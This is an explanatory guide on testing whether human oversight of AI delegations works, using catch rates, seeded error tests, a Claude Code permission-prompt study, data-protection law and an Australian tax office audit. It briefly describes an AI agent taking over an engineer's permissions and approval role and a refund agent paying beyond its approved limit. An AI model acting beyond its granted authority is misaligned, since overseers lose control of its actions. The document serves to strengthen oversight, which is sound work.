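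| Override rate (the share of proposals that a person changes or rejects) | Nobody disagrees with the system any more | The system has improved | Check whether errors fell along with the overrides |
| Copied reasons | Staff paste a phrase to get past a compulsory box | Similar cases have similar reasons | Look for reasons that don't fit the case |
| Cases per reviewer | Staff have more cases than they could read in the time | A better screen saves time, or the cases have become easier | Multiply the cases by a careful reading time and compare the result with the hours worked |

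The refunds team can only approve or refuse, so its override rate is 100% minus its approval rate. In other work, the same decision can count towards both rates. For example, a clerk who rewrites half of a drafted letter and then sends it has approved the letter and also overridden the system.

Time per case is probably the most informative of the five. The retailer planned for three minutes per approval. Suppose the log shows a median of eight seconds, while a careful colleague needs at least 40 seconds to compare the order, the return scan and the customer's reason. Most approvers can't have made that comparison on that screen. The median and the share of approvals under 40 seconds are better figures than the average, because one request left open over lunch adds an hour to the total.

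Comparing approvers also helps. If the software distributes requests at random, all approvers should see roughly the same share of errors, so when one clerk refuses 3% of 1,500 requests and another refuses none, at least one of them is probably getting it wrong.

Managers shouldn't turn any of these indicators into targets. A clerk who has to spend a minute on each case can leave it open without reading it, and a clerk who has to refuse 2% of cases can refuse a few correct refunds.

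Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend tracking review time, overrides and escalations. They warn that people may approve most outputs unchanged either because the system is good or because the review is ceremonial. The logged indicators can't distinguish these two cases, so Kasneci and Kasneci also want organisations to measure how many planted errors reviewers detect.

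### What a 99% approval rate can hide

Staff approved 99% of the refund agent's requests, which is the right rate if 99% of the requests were right. The decisive measure is the *catch rate*, the share of wrong requests that the approvers stopped:

catch rate = errors stopped / (errors stopped + errors approved)

The same 62 refusals fit very different catch rates:

| What happened | Wrong requests | Errors stopped | Catch rate |
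|---|---|---|---|
| The agent was rarely wrong and staff noticed every error | 62 | 62 | 100% |
| The agent was wrong more often, and staff noticed some of its errors | 371 | 62 | 17% |
| The agent was wrong just as often, and staff refused 62 requests at random | 371 | about 4 | 1% |

The log shows refusals but not the errors that staff approved, because nobody noticed them. The reviewer can estimate how many there were by having someone re-examine approved cases, or can measure the catch rate directly by planting errors.

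### Re-examining approved cases

The reviewer draws 200 of the 6,178 approved refunds at random and gives them to an experienced person from outside the refunds team. That person decides each case again from the original order, the return scan and the customer's message, and finds that 10 of the 200 refunds were wrong. That is 5%, so about 309 of all the approved refunds were probably wrong:

0.05 × 6,178 ≈ 309

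62 / (62 + 309) = 62 / 371 ≈ 17%

Staff therefore caught about one error in six. This estimate is rough because the sample is small. The 95% interval for the share of wrong approvals is about 2.7% to 9%, which corresponds to roughly 170 to 550 wrong refunds and a catch rate of 10% to 27%. Even 27% is low for a control the retailer relies on for its larger refunds.

The calculation assumes that all 62 refusals were correct. To test this, the reviewer can have the same person re-examine the 62 refused requests, which shouldn't take more than a day. If only 31 of them deserved a refusal, staff stopped 31 errors out of 340, or 9%. It is best to shuffle the refused and approved cases together and hide the original decisions, because a person who knows a colleague approved a refund may be inclined to agree.

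The reviewer also has to define a wrong decision beforehand. If the retailer discovers three weeks after a payment that the customer was a fraudster, it has lost money, but the approver could not have known. A fair test of the approver uses only the information available at the time. The retailer may want to count such losses separately.

The main weakness of this method is that the second person also misses errors. If that person missed half of them, the true number of wrong approvals would be about 618 and the catch rate 9%. Having two people check the same cases separately gives some idea of how many errors reviewers miss, since any error found by only one of them was missed by the other.

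### Planting known errors

In a *seeded test*, the reviewer plants known errors among the ordinary cases and counts how many the approvers catch. Because the reviewer already knows the right answers, the result doesn't depend on how well a second person spots errors. The retailer's reviewer plants 60 wrong refund requests, and staff refuse 9 of them, a catch rate of 15% with a 95% interval of about 8% to 26%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would take about 200 planted errors, which is hard to justify when 60 are enough to show that staff miss most errors.

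A badly run test can harm customers, upset staff or produce a meaningless number. It needs several safeguards:

- The payment service blocks every planted refund, even after an approval, and the orders belong to invented customers.
- A senior manager authorises the test in writing. Someone outside the refunds team keeps the list of planted cases and can call off any alarm they cause, for instance if a clerk reports one to the fraud department.
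- Staff know that the retailer runs such tests, but not when, or which cases are planted. In some countries the retailer must also consult employee representatives first.
- The planted errors resemble mistakes the agent has really made, such as those from the re-examination. An absurd refund for 400 toasters would test only whether the approver is awake.
- The reviewer spreads the planted cases thinly over approvers, days and hours. Ten a week among some 200 genuine requests would take six weeks.
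- The retailer uses the result to judge the control and doesn't discipline individuals over it. With six approvers, each sees only about ten planted errors, too few for a fair judgement of anyone.
- The reviewer removes the planted cases from the retailer's statistics afterwards and tells the team the result.

The reviewer should also count the genuine, correct refunds that staff refused in the same weeks. The 15% means little without that number, because a clerk who refused every refund would have a perfect catch rate.

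The re-examination gave 17% and the seeded test 15%. Both intervals are wide, so the close match is partly luck. Re-examination uses real errors but can overlook some of them. In a seeded test, every planted error is known, but these may be easier or harder to catch than the agent's own. Because the methods have different weaknesses, a low figure from both is much harder to attribute to a flaw in either one.

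A low catch rate doesn't show why people miss errors. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe that error detection depends on whether people can detect the errors at all, whether the overseers can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The reviewer can separate some of these causes by giving the 51 missed cases back to the same approvers, with no queue and no time limit. If they now find 40 of the errors, the screen and their training are probably good enough, and the trouble is workload or habit. If they still miss most of them, the design of the control is at fault. For example, the screen might show a green tick for a return scan that belongs to a different item.

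### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The refund figures are invented, but a large seeded test in 2026 gave a similar result. Anthropic published it that August in the article announcing the new default for Claude Code. According to the article, users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans, so they evidently do push back on some questions. The 39% isn't a catch rate either, since a user may reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently.

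For the experiment, a research company recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt could not run the dangerous command.

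Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. People stopped only six commands that the automated check let through, while it blocked 800 that people approved. Requiring approval from both would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automated check alone.

Human approval became an even weaker check as prompts accumulated. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The obvious explanation is tiredness and habit, but people who click quickly may also get through more prompts, so the late figure may include a larger share of careless testers.

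There are good reasons to be careful with these numbers. Anthropic designed the study, built the automated check that did well in it, and sells the product that runs longer when people interrupt it less. The check targets destructive and irreversible commands, so testing it on "clearly dangerous" commands favors it. The article doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in the experiment.

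The setting was also artificial. The testers had nothing to lose, which may have made them less careful than developers working on their own code. But they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. It isn't clear which effect was stronger.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Real sessions are less artificial, but this comparison has other problems. The company looked only at sessions that its own safety system had flagged, and an AI model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

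These results don't give a catch rate for refunds, insurance claims or job applications, but they do make it unsafe to assume that an approver catches most errors just because the errors look obvious afterwards. An organisation can copy the study design at modest cost to measure the catch rate for its own staff and cases.

### Whether automated checks should replace routine approvals

Anthropic concludes that automated checks should take over most routine approvals while people concentrate on larger decisions. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Many users seem to want something similar. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed aimed for efficient oversight and accepted that it wouldn't be perfect.

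The objection to automated checks is that nobody can hold them to account. The affected customer may find that no person considered the case, and the organisation can blame the vendor. Human approval also forces a pause before an irreversible action, which can be useful even when the approver isn't very attentive.

Whether this objection succeeds depends on what the approver contributes. A clerk who sees 40 requests in an afternoon and catches 15% of the errors can take the blame for a wrong payment but has little control over it. Gaube and colleagues describe this as responsibility without the agency to prevent harm, and warn that it creates an illusion of control.

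*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes an earlier and broader version of this argument. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms, such as the risk scores that judges see before deciding on bail. He found that they assume people can reliably oversee such systems, which most of the research contradicts. Requiring oversight also gives agencies a false sense of security about flawed algorithms, and lets agencies and vendors shift the blame to the frontline worker who approved the decision.

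Green proposes requiring evidence that human oversight works, rather than dropping oversight and letting the algorithms decide. An agency would first justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable and include evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification before the agency could use the algorithm. Without that evidence, the agency shouldn't use the algorithm, even with a person in the loop. Green's own evidence comes mostly from older prediction tools in government, so the results may not apply to an agent that pays refunds. An agency using such an agent should still have evidence that its oversight works, and a seeded test is one way to get it.

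Kasneci and Kasneci want to replace claims that a person is "in the loop" with tests of *reviewing power*. An organisation would have to show that its reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection from pressure to reach an independent judgement. It would also have to set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, name someone responsible for the whole system, and decide in advance which failures would make it stop or withdraw the system. Their paper is a perspective piece with no new experiment. It doesn't explain how to plant errors safely to test reviewers, or what share of them reviewers should catch.

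The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the retailer can remove the approver and still keep an accountable owner. If an automated check replaces routine approvals, Ingrid Maas has to answer for that check and needs to know how well it works on the retailer's own refunds. She can test it with the same 60 planted errors. If it catches even half of the 371 wrong requests, wrong payments fall from 309 to about 186. She should repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the check.

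Automated checks, however, tend to miss the same kind of error every time, while tired people miss errors somewhat at random. One gap in an automated check can therefore produce hundreds of similar losses, which is a good reason to keep people re-examining a sample even where the automated check does better on average.

Replacing routine approvals seems well justified for refunds of a few hundred euros, provided the tests support it. The case is weaker when someone's job, benefits or housing is at stake, because those decisions often depend on circumstances that no existing check covers, and the person may have a legal right to human involvement.

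### What counts in law as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make them only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. A €130 refund probably isn't significant enough for the rule to apply, but the rule probably does apply if the same retailer screens job applicants with AI.

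The leading judgment from the EU's highest court, the CJEU, is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency in the case. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which scores people on how likely they are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the information and that its business partners made the decisions. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a score could determine the outcome without the rules on automated decisions applying to it.

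This rests on a factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Figures on how often staff depart from a system's advice could therefore matter in court. The judgment doesn't specify what a bank employee would have to do for a decision to count as more than automated. It also leaves open whether careful staff who nearly always agree with an accurate score are drawing strongly on it.

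Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The rule has applied since 5 February 2026 and does not cover earlier decisions, according to the lawyer Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains what it considers meaningful in draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). ADM stands for automated decision-making. The human reviewer should:

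- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
- take the relevant data and factors into account.

This test applies to every decision about a person. The ICO rejects occasional spot-checks because the unchecked decisions would have no human involvement, and it wants organisations to record how the reviewer was involved. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) shows that the ICO had already advised that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the system's recommendation.

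The guidance was still a draft in August, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI, which courts will have to consider in relevant cases.

In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of a report on automated recruitment, the regulator found that most employers believed their tools only supported decisions made by people, but the evidence indicated that many decisions were solely automated in practice. In one case study, a manager received each candidate's answers with a red, amber or green score. She had been trained to review every candidate, but she studied the green ones and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked the button to reject them.

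An average would hide this problem, because the minutes spent on green candidates offset the seconds spent on red ones. A reviewer should therefore calculate time per case and override rate separately for each type of recommendation. In recruitment, the reviewer should also re-examine both accepted and rejected candidates, because people rarely notice when an applicant is wrongly rejected.

The ICO lets UK employers choose between meaningful human involvement for each candidate and automated decisions with legal safeguards. Those safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them make their case, ask for human intervention and contest the result. An organisation that measures a catch rate of 15% might be more honest, and possibly fairer to applicants, if it chose automated decisions with these safeguards. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

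None of the five conditions includes a catch rate. An approver could meet all of them, read every case and still miss most errors. The opposite can also happen, when an automated check catches nearly every error but no person considers the case. A seeded test is useful evidence that human involvement has an effect, but it can't settle the legal question alone.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include many tools for recruitment and credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum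 share of errors that overseers must catch.

The EU has deferred these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so an employer in the EU that relies on a manager clicking "approve" to keep its hiring decisions outside Article 22 needs to find out now whether the manager reads the applications.

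## Signs that accountability has become ceremonial

A retailer that has tested its approvers still depends on other people to keep its AI delegations under control. An owner answers for each delegation, a committee authorises new ones, managers sign reviews and grant exceptions, and auditors follow up on faults. Their work can become ceremonial, just as approvals can, but this is harder to notice because there are fewer decisions to examine. A clerk decides hundreds of cases a month, while a committee may decide ten a year.

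### Why organisations keep structures that don't control the work

*Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, argues that organisations often adopt departments, rules and plans because governments, funders and the public expect a proper organisation to have them. The usual explanation had been that these structures exist to coordinate people. Meyer and Rowan argued that having them brings legitimacy, which helps the organisation survive whether or not the work improves. This was their explanation for why so many organisations have formal structures that bear little relation to the daily work.

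Following every rule to the letter can get in the way of the work. Organisations get around this by *decoupling*, keeping the formal structure for outsiders to see while staff work as they think best. This doesn't require anyone to lie, but it lasts only if nobody looks closely, so managers assume that everyone is competent and acting in good faith, and they avoid inspections or treat them as a formality.

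For AI delegation, the theory predicts that organisations will set up committees, principles and accountable officials once outsiders expect them, regardless of how much AI they use. It also predicts they will avoid checks that might embarrass them. A review of 23 Australian government agencies with legal authority to automate decisions fits this fairly well. All 23 had published the general information that freedom of information law requires, but only four disclosed that they automate decisions, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Some of the other 19 may not automate any decisions, though the reviewers found outside evidence that two of them probably do.

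Meyer and Rowan expected less decoupling where people can easily measure the results. The refund agent's mistakes cost money, so someone may eventually count them. Accountability is more likely to become ceremonial with an AI system that ranks job applicants, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed.

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made a related argument in *The Audit Society* (1997), his book on the rapid growth of auditing in Britain since the 1980s. Auditors can rarely judge the quality of teaching or medical care directly, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it, and may end up certifying paperwork. Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. A few people may produce documents for the auditors while everyone else carries on as before, or staff may do their work less well because they have changed it to produce the evidence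 auditors want.

If Power is right, the refund agent's delegation record will get longer and tidier with each review, but the approvers will catch no more errors than before. The team leader might spend Friday afternoons filling in an oversight form instead of reading refunds. The review itself can also become one more document on file. Neither work measures how often any of this happens, so both give reasons to test a structure but don't show that any particular one is ceremonial.

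### Signs, innocent explanations and tests

| Sign | Evidence to request | Innocent explanation | Test that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner has left or can't describe the system | The staff list and the owner's last decision about the system | The owner is new, or the deputy does the job | Ask the owner, then the deputy, to explain a recent decision without notice |
| A committee has never refused or withdrawn a delegation | First and final versions of every proposal, and the minutes | Staff drop or improve weak proposals before the meeting | Look for changes that the committee caused; if there are none, submit a proposal with a known flaw |
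| An owner signs many reviews at once | The time of each signature and the record of who opened which report | The owner did the reviews over several weeks and signed them together | Check whether the owner opened the evidence before signing and can describe what it showed |
| Managers renew exceptions without discussion | The original reason, the number of renewals and current use | The reason is obvious and still applies | Have someone who didn't grant the exception decide it as a new request |
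| Auditors or managers close findings on a promise | The evidence on file at closing | The team fixed the fault but didn't file the proof | Repeat the test that produced the finding |
| Risk ratings cluster just below the threshold for scrutiny | All scores, earlier drafts and the reasons for changes | Teams restricted their systems to stay below the threshold | Have someone rate a sample from both sides again without seeing the scores |
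| A checklist marks a document as approved, but the document has no approval | Both documents and their dates | The approval is in another file | Find an approval dated before the system went live |

A committee that approves every proposal may still be reviewing them properly. Suppose the retailer's committee has approved all 31 delegations in the register. If each proposal had a 1 in 20 chance of deserving refusal, there is about a 20% chance (0.95^31) that even a perfect committee would have approved them all. If each had a 1 in 10 chance, the probability of 31 correct approvals falls to about 4%. The reviewer therefore needs to know how good the proposals were. A committee can also have a real effect without refusing anything, for example by making a team lower a spending limit before approving its proposal.

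A reviewer can test a committee by submitting a proposal with a deliberate flaw. The chair of the board's audit committee can authorise the test, and the reviewer withdraws the proposal before anyone acts on it. Members should be able to find the flaw by reading the papers. For example, the proposal might name an owner who left the company in March.

Bulk signatures are easier to judge because access records usually show whether the manager opened the logs before signing. A manager who signs 12 reviews in 18 minutes spends an average of 90 seconds on each, which is too short to read a log but long enough to sign a review finished the week before.

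Suppose the retailer scores its systems for risk from 0 to 100 and sends those with 60 or more to the committee. Eleven systems score between 55 and 59, and one scores between 60 and 64. If the threshold had no influence, systems this close to it would be about equally likely to fall on either side, and at least 11 of the 12 would fall below it only about 0.3% of the time (13/4,096). Something is probably pulling scores down, as the Dutch auditors suspected was happening in government departments. But a threshold is also supposed to influence people. A team could get from 62 to 58 by removing the system's right to make payments, which reduces the risk, or by changing "serious" to "moderate" on the form, which reduces only the score.

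Even well-run organisations can close findings early. The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) checked how the country's industry department had handled 16 earlier recommendations. The department had a proper process and had fully implemented 12, but it had closed one that was only partly implemented. A reviewer who counted closed recommendations would have missed this.

### Asking the owner without notice

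Documents can't show whether an owner understands the delegation, so the reviewer has to ask the owner. Owners should know that the retailer runs such tests, but not when it will run them.

1. The reviewer picks two cases from the past fortnight, one at random and one close to a limit in the delegation record.
2. The reviewer visits the owner and asks for half an hour. The owner may use any records they normally have, but may not call the technical team first.
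3. For each case, the owner explains what the system did, which rule allowed it, what information it used and who checked the result.
4. The owner then explains how they would have learned of a mistake, what they last changed about the delegation and how they would stop the system.
5. The reviewer compares the answers with the log and the record, and repeats the test with the deputy on another day.

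Ingrid Maas, who owns the refund agent, has to justify the decision to let it act, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires. She doesn't have to explain the model's internal calculations, and she can look up answers. But answering most of the questions with "You'd have to ask IT" is a failure.

The case close to a limit matters because only 2% of the agent's requests led to an unapproved payment. If Maas learns that the limit in the payment service has changed only when the reviewer shows her a €130 refund that nobody approved, her signature on the last review meant little.

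A poor log can also cause a poor answer. If neither Maas nor the reviewer can reconstruct the case from the records, the retailer should fix the log before blaming her. A manager who answers well may understand the system but have no power over it.

### The stop drill

In a stop drill, the owner must get the system stopped within a set time, which should depend on how much damage the retailer can accept. Suppose the agent could pay out its daily €15,000 in 90 minutes if something went badly wrong, and the retailer is willing to lose €2,500. The agent would pay out that much in 15 minutes, so Maas's time limit is 15 minutes.

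1. A senior manager authorises the drill in writing and chooses a quiet hour. The refunds team stands ready to take over, and an observer can call the drill off.
2. The observer phones the owner, says that this is a drill, describes a fault such as payments to accounts under fraud review, and starts the clock.
3. The owner has the agent stopped by whatever means they would really use. The observer writes down every call and every delay.
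4. The clock stops when the payment service rejects a test payment from the agent's account to an invented customer. A message that the agent is off isn't enough.
5. The observer checks for payments still in the queue, scheduled jobs and other accounts that the agent can use.
6. The owner restarts the agent in writing, as the delegation record requires. The retailer later repeats the drill with the deputy, outside office hours.

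During a drill, Maas might discover that she lost the access she needs to switch off the agent when the IT department replaced the payment service. She calls IT, which takes nine minutes to find the right person and another four to cut off the agent's access. The 37 refunds already in the queue still go out over the next hour. The drill has failed, even though the delegation record correctly names Maas as the person with the authority to stop the agent.

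Stopping some systems, such as one that sorts emergency calls, could hurt people. In those cases, the organisation can run the drill on a copy or have staff talk through each step. Both are weaker evidence, because the live system may have connections that the copy lacks.

A drill also can't show whether the owner would dare to stop the agent in the week before Christmas. The reviewer can ask whether anyone has ever stopped a system outside a drill and, if so, how their manager reacted.

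### The Australian tax office

The Australian National Audit Office's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (24 February 2025) mainly covers July 2022 to June 2024. The auditors examined the governance of AI across the tax office, 14 models it had put into use between July 2023 and mid-May 2024, and a group of models that assess claims for work-related expenses. They found the arrangements "partly effective", and the tax office agreed to all seven recommendations.

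In May 2024, the office had 43 AI models of its own in production, most of which estimated the risk that a taxpayer's claims were wrong. Its data ethics framework had been mandatory since January 2022, but in August 2024, 32 of the 43 models (74%) had no completed data ethics assessment.

The duty to complete an assessment applied only to new or significantly changed models, so the 74% isn't quite a breach rate. Of the 22 new models, 12 had no assessment. The tax office considered two of the older models significantly changed, and neither had an assessment. That makes 14 missing assessments out of 24, or 58%. But ANAO pointed out that the office's own guidance counts updates to the data or the model as significant changes, so the true number of breaches is between 14 and 32. A reviewer should report how many systems a rule covered alongside the number of breaches.

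The sign-offs are more worrying. Staff had confirmed in quality checklists that all 33 design documents for the 14 recent models were "reviewed and accepted" before the models went live. The auditors found no evidence of approval for 15 of the 33. The tax office replied that staff finalise these documents when they deliver a model, and may record updates elsewhere.

Other parts of the structure existed but did little. The office set up a panel in November 2021 to consider difficult ethics questions, but it had not met by April 2024. Hardly any such questions could have reached the panel because so few assessments were completed, though it is also possible that none came up. For two years, nobody reviewed the cloud provider's regular reports on its security controls. Internal audit told the office's audit committee in March 2022 that it had found gaps in AI governance and given advice on them,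 but the office could not find that advice when ANAO asked for it.

ANAO also found no evidence that anyone regularly monitored the performance of the 14 models. None had been in use for a full year, and the office said suitable measures were hard to develop for ten of them. It did monitor some of the models for work-related expenses and reported that more than 97% of the cases these models selected led to an adjustment. The regular reports didn't compare this with the rate before the models were introduced, so readers couldn't tell how much the models had helped.

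Power's criticism applies to this audit too. The auditors mostly examined governance and records, and the Auditor-General wrote that her office still had to build the skills to test more deeply how AI tools work. The audit can't show whether the models made mistakes, and a missing record doesn't prove that nobody did the work. But the auditors compared the checklists with the documents behind them, which is how they found the 15 missing approvals.

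The tax office planned to have a full register of its models, with performance monitoring, by December 2026. As of early October, that deadline is more than two months away and there is little public sign of progress. In its AI transparency statement of February 2026, the office claims to monitor AI closely but mentions neither the register nor the deadline. Its chief data officer described the office's AI plans in April but didn't report on model monitoring (Watson (2026), in *Speech to Australian Government Data Summit*). iTnews' *ATO trials multimodal AI models for auditing work-related expenses* describes a "learning loop" in which staff rate the documents that one tool selects for them. This gives useful feedback on that tool but doesn't amount to monitoring all the models.

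### Still being introduced, or ceremonial?

A new framework has gaps because people haven't finished introducing it, so a reviewer who calls every gap ceremonial will often be unfair. One way to tell an unfinished rollout from a ceremonial rule is to look at the newest systems. If people are adopting the rule, those systems should comply first, even if older ones don't yet.

ANAO's figures imply that the tax office had assessed none of the eight models it introduced between January 2022 and June 2023, but ten of the 14 it introduced afterwards. This improvement may come from one team completing one form, because two assessments between them covered all the assessed models, and ten of the 14 recent models belonged to a single project.

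The reviewer can also check whether a missing step ever stops a launch. Business managers at the tax office approved all 14 models, including the four without an ethics assessment, so the assessment evidently wasn't required for launch.

Deadlines that move repeatedly are useful evidence. The tax office expected to finish a general AI policy in 2024, then by December 2025. In February 2026 it promised a standalone policy "soon" in its AI transparency statement, and the promise was still there after the latest revision on 1 May, according to ANU Cybernetics' *ATO AI transparency statement*, a page that tracks the statement's wording. The office did already have rules on which AI tools staff may use. The dates also varied for its plan to reduce the risk of failing to use its data effectively, which was due in December 2024 according to one internal document and in December 2027 according to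 another. When the auditors asked which was right, the office said 2029.

The office was frank about its weaknesses in its own files, though. It rated its controls against data misuse as only partly effective, and recorded that it had too little evidence to judge whether its ethics check for models worked. An organisation that cared only about appearances would probably have rated itself higher. During the audit, the office also set up a governance committee and completed the overdue ethics assessment for the expenses models. ANAO didn't check how well these changes worked, and both theories would predict a burst of changes during an audit.

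On this evidence, the monitoring was probably unfinished work, since the office had acknowledged the gap and set a date. That will be hard to maintain if December 2026 passes with a new deadline and no working register. The quality checklists look ceremonial, unless the missing approvals are in another file. The ethics assessments are harder to classify, because more than two years is a long time to introduce a form.

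### The value of imperfect formality

Formal rules can be worth having even when people follow them badly. ANAO could report the missing assessments only because the tax office had adopted a framework that required them. An agency with no framework would have had nothing to breach, and the same audit might have made it look better. Similarly, a board can question a named owner even if that person knows little about the system. If no owner is named, each department can refer the board to another.

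Public commitments also give outsiders something to quote later. Watson told his audience that if the tax office can't explain, defend or audit an AI system, "we shouldn't deploy it". He may have meant this as reassurance, but an auditor can now cite it when asking for an explanation of any model in production. If reviewers treat every unmet commitment as hypocrisy, organisations may promise less.

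This defence of formality holds only if someone checks whether practice matches the promise. Outsiders who see a committee and a policy may stop asking questions, a risk Green raised about human oversight. Kasneci and Kasneci write that some failures weaken the people and institutions that would have caught them, so a structure can remain in place after the organisation has lost the ability to use it.

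The defence is much stronger when a structure's gaps are visible than when the structure hides them. The tax office's checklists marked 15 unapproved design documents as accepted, so nobody had a reason to check. Someone might have chased the approvals if the checklists had shown they were missing.

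## What to do when rule and practice differ

A mismatch between the written rule and actual practice doesn't show which of them should change. Someone with authority over the delegation has to decide that, and they have four options.

| Decision | When it fits | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bring practice back to the rule | The reason for the rule still holds, and people can follow it | Why practice moved, and whether staff have the time and tools to comply |
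| Ratify the practice (change the record to permit it) | The practice works at least as well as the rule, and the organisation would have approved it if asked | Everything a new delegation needs, plus the results of the unauthorised period |
| Redesign the control | The aim is right, but the control doesn't achieve it | A measured failure, such as a low catch rate, and a test of the replacement |
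| End the delegation | No affordable control makes the risk acceptable, or nobody needs the work any more | The remaining risk, and a plan for who does the work instead |

The choice depends heavily on why practice changed. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) require auditors to look for the root cause, together with management where possible. The simplest way is to ask "why?" several times. Suppose someone raised a refund limit because approvals took four days and customers complained. Lowering the limit will bring back the complaints, and someone will probably raise it again a few months later.

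Redesign is appropriate when people can follow the rule exactly without getting its benefit. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 44 of 695 incidents as cases where authority users had granted for one purpose gradually spread to others. In one, an agent took over an engineer's permissions and place in the approval process. The process still counted a second person, although that person no longer made the decision. Reminding staff of the rule would not help there. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes three other ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it live and steering it.

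The option of ending the delegation is easy to overlook. A review in Buiting's design can find that the authority is still valid, needs refinement or needs a broader re-authorisation, but not that it should end. Wolpers counts it as a success when a team retires an automation that is no longer useful enough to justify auditing it. The White House budget office, OMB, requires federal agencies to have a plan to suspend high-impact AI that performs poorly until they have fixed it. If they can't properly reduce the risk, they must stop using it.

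### Ratification that nobody decided

Ratification usually takes the least work of the four decisions, so it is also the easiest to abuse. Suppose Ingrid Maas raises the limit in the refund agent's record from €100 to €150 on the last day of the review. The next reviewer will compare a limit of €150 with payments of up to €150 and find nothing wrong. Whoever changed the setting in week 14 will in effect have set the retailer's policy without anyone assessing the risk.

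The usual argument for doing this is that nothing has gone wrong. In an essay quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI and writes that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Refunds have a similar problem, because a customer who receives €130 by mistake rarely complains.

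The safeguard is to treat ratification as a new delegation:

- The same person or committee approves it. At the retailer this is the committee that approves new delegations, so Maas can't ratify the higher limit alone.
- Someone assesses the risk from the beginning, as if the practice had not started.
- The evidence meets the usual standard. Cases from the unauthorised period can count, but someone outside the team has to choose and check them.
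- The period of unauthorised use stays on file, with its dates, cause and number of cases. The new version takes effect when the approver signs it, and never earlier.

Ratifying an existing practice requires only the same effort as approving a new delegation of similar risk. If a harmless drafting tool would normally need a one-page form, that form is enough. This may still seem heavy for small changes, and a retailer with 28 unregistered AI uses could spend months on paperwork. But ratification shouldn't be quicker than asking beforehand, or staff will learn to start first and ask later.

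### When the staff were right

People who depart from a rule sometimes know more than the person who wrote it. Trade unions can disrupt a workplace by "working to rule", which means doing exactly what the procedures require and nothing else. The tactic works because many procedures fit the job badly, and staff normally compensate for that.

Strict rules can also cause the behaviour they forbid. Bucci and colleagues warn that if people are never allowed to pass on part of their authority, they share passwords instead, which gives the other person far more access than the task needs. Enforcing such a rule more strictly would probably make things worse.

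A reviewer can test a claim that a rule is wrong by asking what would happen if everyone followed it from tomorrow. If some teams already follow it, comparing their errors and delays with those of other teams gives better evidence than opinion. If the staff are right, the organisation should change the rule and thank them. It still needs a record of the period when they worked outside the rule, because a workaround that helped one team may have removed a check that another relied on, as in Snook's account of practical drift.

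### Exceptions and interim limits

When a rule is right in general but wrong for a couple of weeks, a time-limited exception avoids changing the rule, provided the exception ends automatically. The payment service should restore the old limit on the end date. The record needs to show who granted the exception, why, and up to what amount. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) adds to this list the evidence that would be needed to retire the exception. In its invented example, the reviewer sees the expiry date next to the current evidence and can then narrow the access, grant a waiver with an end date, reject the change or reverse it.

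An exception may need to end before its end date. Bucci and colleagues argue that authority should end when its justification does, so a two-week exception for a Christmas backlog should end after four days if the backlog has cleared by then. A second request to renew suggests that the exception has become normal practice, and the approver should then decide whether to make it permanent. Publishing exceptions discourages casual ones. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, US agencies must publish their waivers for high-impact AI with a justification.

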